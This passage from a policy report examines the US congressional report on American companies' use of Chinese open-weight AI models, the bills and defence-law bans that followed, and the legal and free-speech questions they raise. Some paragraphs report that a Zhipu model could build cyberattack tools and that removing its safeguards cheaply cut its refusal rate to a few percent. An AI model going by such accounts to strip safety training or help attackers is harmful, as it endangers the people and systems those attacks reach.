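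The company details are the most useful part, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives many of them. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

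DoorDash had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run them. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The chairmen fairly called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". They chose companies they had reason to think were using Chinese models, so the cases show how such companies work but not how many there are. None of the details show that a company lost customer data or suffered a break-in because its model was Chinese. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately replied to a request for comment.

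### The five findings

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee organised the report around five findings. With the main figures that Bot Mutiny took from the text, they are:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but this use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading online library of open models over the previous year.
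2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and the US has no competitive alternative. In the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms also supply training data. Those firms reportedly earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories.
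4. Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and the developers have begun to seek payment.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may not detect how differently they behave.

The first finding is probably right, although downloads are a poor measure of use. One engineer may download ten models and use none, while Airbnb can download one and run it 250,000 times a day. Figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, are a better measure. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic in August 2026, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such figures could "drastically understate" total use because they miss companies that run models on their own machines.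 The figures could also overstate it, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and a large company that buys only from OpenAI doesn't need it.

Few dispute that price drives adoption. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes a founder who used open models to cut a monthly AI bill from $800 to nothing. It also mentions Lindy, an AI assistant company that replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with a DeepSeek model.

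The two halves of the third finding are in tension, because if Chinese laboratories buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of training data from American firms each year, some of their progress comes from lawful purchases. The chairmen relied on the federal advisory for the rest of the finding, which is subject to the same dispute over how much distillation contributes.

The chairmen quoted Chinese sources to support their fourth finding. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences for Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairmen added that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

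These are signs of a real policy, but perhaps not of a settled plan to make foreigners dependent on Chinese models and then charge them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) pointed out that Xi called in a July 2026 speech both for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. If Beijing does restrict new models, it may do so because, like Washington, it fears misuse. Companies that have already downloaded a model could keep running it, but they would have to look elsewhere for a better one.

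The evidence for the fifth finding is more alarming. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer considered it comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Removing most of the model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to 3–6%. The chairmen also cited reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks that autumn had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

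This danger has little to do with Airbnb, however, because a hacker can download Zhipu's weights whether or not American companies use them. The chairmen combined the risk that a Chinese model might do harm inside an American business with the risk that a criminal might misuse one, though the two need different remedies.

Chinese developers differ in how they handle the second problem. To make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training before releasing it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking.

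### How far ahead are American models?

*DeepSeek Unmasked* opened with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US led China by about three months, not the 18 months that some in the industry claimed. In the 2026 report, the chairmen wrote that no one could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas, above all cybersecurity.

The chairmen's own example suggests a gap close to six months, since they compared Zhipu's model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Other estimates for cybersecurity are similar. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months.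 The old assumption was therefore still roughly right about the length of the gap, at least for open-weight models in general. The chairmen have a stronger case when they dispute the word "safely", because a six-month lag gives little protection if the American model was already too dangerous to release.

The gap looks smaller when researchers measure general ability. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The executive gave the same figure in April 2025 without giving a method. The two estimates are therefore hard to compare, but they don't support the idea that China has been steadily closing the gap. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. This supports the chairmen's second finding, since an American company that wants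 to run its own model loses about three months of progress if it avoids Chinese models.

### Another Huawei?

The chairmen built their argument around Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about both in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that Chinese AI models could be worse, because developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

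The committees are right that models are harder to trace than telecoms equipment, and Composer 2 is a good example. But models are usually easier to replace. Removing one doesn't require work on cell towers, and DoorDash expected to switch most of its uses almost at once. A downloaded model also doesn't depend on its maker for maintenance, whereas telecoms equipment often does. The comparison works best for companies that have built a product on top of a Chinese model, because they would have to repeat their own training and testing on a new one.

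The chairmen made 12 recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. They proposed a national initiative for open-weight models that would give the companies building them access to federal computing power. They also urged Trump to have government agencies use those companies' products, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

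To make models easier to trace, they wanted a standard for recording a model's origins and an "AI bill of materials" listing an AI product's components. They also called for systematic testing of Chinese models, and for bans on using them in federal systems, in contract work and in the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure.

The proposal for an American alternative has the widest support. Uren argued that without one, companies will keep turning to China whatever obstacles Washington creates. Brookings, another think tank, also wants better American open models but opposes restrictions much more strongly. It compares the restrictions to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the US, which it says have raised prices and reduced choice. It also says people who call for limits on Chinese models cite security threats "with little to no supporting evidence".

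That goes too far, given what NIST and CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's models. But their results concern particular models and weaknesses, so they support testing each model before use more than treating every Chinese model alike. A good American open-weight model would reduce dependence on Beijing, but it would do little to stop hackers, who could strip its safeguards too.

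## What would bans on Chinese models forbid, and which have become law?

No federal law stops a private American company from running a Chinese open-weight model. Congress has banned DeepSeek from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and contractors' work for the Defense Department. It has also given the Treasury power to restrict some American investment in Chinese AI. Broader proposals have stalled, including the broadest, which Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1.

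### Hawley's plan to cut the ties

Hawley's bill, S. 321, is U.S. Congress' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). It contains four bans:

- Imports: starting 180 days after the bill became law, nobody could import AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China.
- Exports: from the same day, nobody could send AI technology or intellectual property to China or transfer it within China.
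- Research: Americans could not do AI research or development in China, do it with or for a Chinese "entity of concern", or exchange research information with one.
- Investment: after a year, Americans could not knowingly own a stake in such an entity, or lend to it, if it worked on AI and also supported China's military technology strategy, helped develop surveillance or was implicated in human rights abuses.

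The entities of concern include every university and laboratory organised under Chinese law, every company based or mainly listed in China, and the Chinese government, Communist Party and army. Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China. An entity needs no military ties to qualify, so the research ban would apply to the University of Hong Kong just as it would to a Chinese army laboratory.

The import ban depends on where the technology was made rather than who made it. It could cover a model that Microsoft built in Beijing but not one that Alibaba built in Singapore. It also covers far more than models, because Hawley defined AI to include almost any software that uses computation to "determine outcomes" or collect data, and intellectual property to include any copyrighted work. The ban would therefore cover a Chinese research paper that could help someone build an AI system.

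Hawley argued in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that "every dollar and gig of data" flowing into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. That argument supports restricting investment, and perhaps DeepSeek's app, but it gives little reason to ban downloaded weights, which are free and send no data back.

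### Could downloading DeepSeek lead to prison?

Hawley's bill would apply ECRA's criminal penalties to its import and export bans, which is why many news outlets reported that people could get 20 years in prison for downloading DeepSeek. Those penalties, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, apply only to wilful violations, which generally means that the person knew the conduct was illegal. Someone who broke the ban by mistake would face a civil penalty.

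Hawley's bill does not make clear whether a download would count as an import. It takes its definition of "export" from ECRA, where the term includes electronic transmission, but leaves "importation" undefined. A court might read "importation" to include electronic transmission too, especially because the ban covers intellectual property. Or it might follow a 2015 federal appeals court decision that a trade law on imported "articles" did not cover digital files. The Commerce Department could try to settle the question in the regulations the bill would require within 90 days.

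Even if downloads count as imports, someone in the United States who copies R1 from an American website may not be the importer. The bill also doesn't forbid possessing or using a model, so people who downloaded R1 before the ban took effect could keep running it. The headlines were right only if the bill is read broadly, and only about people who deliberately downloaded the model after the ban began.

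A person who broke the research ban could be fined up to $1 million and an organisation up to $100 million, and either would lose federal contracts and grants. The ban carries no prison term. The bill would also add the offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, so a permanent resident convicted of working with a Chinese university could be deported.

### What critics said about the bill

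The import ban would be very hard to obey, because American AI software already contains Chinese code. Gupta and Reddie (2025) gave the example of PyTorch in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*. PyTorch is the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, and it includes work by engineers at Chinese organisations. The bill sets no minimum for how much of a program must come from China before the ban applies. Companies also struggle to trace the origins of their software, even though the government began requiring lists of components in 2021.

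Gupta and Reddie had a similar objection to the export ban. An American researcher who posted code online might break the law if a Chinese laboratory downloaded it, because Hawley's bill lacks the existing export rules' exemption for published material.

Gupta and Reddie's evidence on joint research is less convincing. They reported that 19% of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author while only 10% of Chinese papers have an American one, and concluded that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. But both percentages are based on the same joint papers. They differ because China publishes about twice as many papers, and they don't show who approached whom. Gupta and Reddie also described the investment clause as a blanket ban, although it applies only to entities with links to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

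They were right that the bill was unlikely to pass without heavy changes. As of July 2026, it had no cosponsors and no recorded action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025).

A milder form of the investment ban did become law in the NDAA for fiscal 2026. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act lets the Treasury restrict American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI, in China and other "countries of concern". Kraus (2026) explained in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the Treasury already had rules of this kind under an order Biden issued in 2023. The new act gave these rules a firmer legal basis and authorised $150 million a year for two years to run the programme.

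### Bans on government use

Most members of Congress who wanted to act against Chinese models focused narrowly on the government's own devices. A 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices had set a precedent. In February 2025, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would require federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's app and any successor from High-Flyer, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security research. By August, BusinessWorld reported, senators from both parties had introduced bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices and to stop contractors from using it in government work.

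A ban on one named company doesn't cover similar companies that emerge later. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced in June 2025, would use a list instead. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials who assess risks in government purchases, would list AI from companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and update the list every 180 days. Agencies could not buy or use listed AI without an exception, for example for research or counterterrorism. Congress has passed neither this bill nor the No DeepSeek Act.

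Congress did pass two sections of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025. The first, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the secretary of defense 30 days to order the removal of all AI developed by DeepSeek, by High-Flyer, or by any company that High-Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. The ban covers models as well as apps, so it applies even to R1's weights running on a Pentagon server. Contractors may not use such AI to perform a Defense Department contract.

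For other Chinese AI, the secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance within the same 30 days. The guidance could cover AI that the secretary judged to be a national security risk if it came from a company that was based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, was under one of those countries' unmitigated influence, or was on certain government blacklists. Contractors would also have to stop using any AI the guidance covered in their Pentagon work.

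Section 1532 automatically bans only DeepSeek and High-Flyer, but some summaries don't distinguish this ban from the section's other part. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as a ban on AI from all four countries, and *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, treats AI from any Chinese company as already covered. The Pentagon had apparently not extended the ban further by 29 July 2026. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that day, Cotton (2026) wrote that the Pentagon barred DeepSeek, and he proposed extending the ban to other Chinese models.

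The secretary can waive either ban case by case for scientific research, security testing, military and intelligence operations, or "mission critical functions". The last phrase is broad enough to cover a system the Pentagon finds hard to replace, though the secretary must take steps to reduce the risk.

The second provision, section 6604, requires the director of national intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from the intelligence agencies' systems. Kraus reads it as a ban on the app and therefore as narrower than section 1532.

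Congress may change these rules in the NDAA for fiscal 2027. Cooper and Burke noted in October 2026 that the Senate Armed Services Committee had also approved a version. AI was one of the main China subjects in both chambers' bills, along with Taiwan and supply chains, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). The House and Senate must agree on a single text before the bill can become law.

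### What a company running Qwen would have to do

An American company might run Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers to answer customers' questions. Its obligations would depend mainly on whether it worked for the government:

| Measure | Status | With no government customers | With a Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 321 | Proposed | It could keep its copy, but downloading a new version might be illegal | The same |
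| Section 1532 | Law | No effect | It may use Qwen unless the secretary issues guidance against it |
| Section 6604 | Law | No effect | No effect |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Proposed | No effect | No effect |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed | No effect | If Qwen were on the list, the Pentagon could not buy or use it in the company's product |
| Cotton's contractor ban | Proposed in a letter | No effect | It would have to stop using Qwen, at least for government work |

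Hawley's bill could expose a company to a $100 million fine even if it never downloaded another Chinese model. If one of its engineers found a fault in Qwen and sent Alibaba a correction, that might count as transferring research information to an entity of concern.

The Pentagon contract currently restricts only some of the company's use of Chinese models. If the company writes software for the Army, it can use Qwen to help write the code, but not R1. It could still use R1 to serve its other customers, because section 1532 covers only work on the contract.

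Cotton did not say whether his ban would have the same limit. The 2018 law against Huawei equipment generally stops agencies from hiring a company that relies on the equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. If Congress copied that rule for Chinese models, a company that relied on Qwen would have to choose between the model and its government customers.

### The fight over private use

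The argument over private companies became much louder in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered several indirect restrictions the year before. These included:

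- putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach
- using the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains against the models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all of these, but some had since left the government. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. That doesn't contradict Axios, whose sources mostly described ways to discourage companies without banning the models outright.

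The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. A listing would therefore have much less legal effect than Axios described when it wrote that it would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". A cautious corporate lawyer might still tell a client to switch models.

Nearly 200 companies sent letters to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios on 22 July through a new group, the Little Tech Association. The signatories included Y Combinator, an investor, and Proton, a Swiss privacy company, though most reports called the group American startups. They wanted better American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They warned that losing Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3 would amount to a "tax on intelligence", according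 to *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. They argued that a ban would only weaken American startups and would not stop the models from spreading.

Suhail Doshi, a member of the group, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" and that Anthropic would benefit. Some startups probably depend on cheap Chinese models, but Doshi gave no evidence for the number. DoorDash's experience suggests that many companies could switch quickly, though a startup with little money would struggle more to pay the higher bills.

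Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a separate letter supporting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, the companies argued that open models are safer because more people can find and fix their faults. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, the Open Source Initiative argued that if Americans couldn't download Chinese models, American security researchers could no longer see what those models can do, while everyone else kept using them. Lawmakers could address this with research exceptions, which section 1532 and the No Adversarial AI Act both have.

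Cotton wrote to Lutnick a week after the startups did, asking for strict chip controls, wider bans for agencies and contractors, and help for American open models. He didn't ask for a ban on private use. He wrote that the contractor ban would also send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives".

Cotton's best example was Cursor, which large defence contractors use to write software for the Pentagon. Section 1532 does not automatically forbid this, because Cursor's main model is based on a model from Moonshot, not one from DeepSeek. Cotton also warned that Chinese models may contain backdoors that audits would miss, but he gave no example of one.

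He cited a doubtful estimate that nearly 80% of startups build on Chinese models. It probably comes from a 2025 remark by Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who was talking only about startups that used open models. Casado later said that 20 to 30% of startups use open models, so the share using Chinese models would be about 16 to 24%.

Cotton and the startups disagree less than their letters suggest. The startups had asked for targeted safeguards, and a ban limited to government work would not affect most of them. But a ban that followed the Huawei approach would force any startup that wanted even one federal customer to give up Chinese models entirely.

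### The First Amendment objection

A ban on downloading published weights would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Alibaba, a foreign company operating abroad, could not claim this protection, but Americans who wanted to download its Qwen models could, and so could American websites that hosted them.

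The challenger would first have to show that weights count as speech. This is harder than it was for source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas, because nobody can understand billions of numbers by reading them. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might find that enough.

To defend a ban in court, the government would likely cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision that unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices relied on the danger that China would collect data on 170 million American users, and they stressed that their ruling was narrow. Their reasoning applies well to DeepSeek's app but not to Qwen running on an American server. The government would need to cite security flaws to justify a ban on downloaded weights. Chinese propaganda would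 be a weaker justification, since courts are most suspicious of laws aimed at particular opinions.

The president might not be able to impose a ban alone, either. Commerce's supply-chain powers come from IEEPA, whose exception for information covers imports as well as exports. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Bans on government use avoid most of these problems, because agencies can generally choose which software they run.

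### Competing instead of banning

Many people on both sides of the argument want more American open models. On 1 September 2026 Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, took the bill as a sign of American anxiety. Publicising the risks would let companies weigh them against the models' lower price without raising the legal problems of a ban.

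The Trump administration was moving in the same direction. Two weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developing more open models at home was key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

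This approach conflicts with the older aim of keeping American models out of China. Chinese companies and the PLA could download a strong American open model as easily as Airbnb could. Releasing such a model could be a crime under Hawley's export ban.
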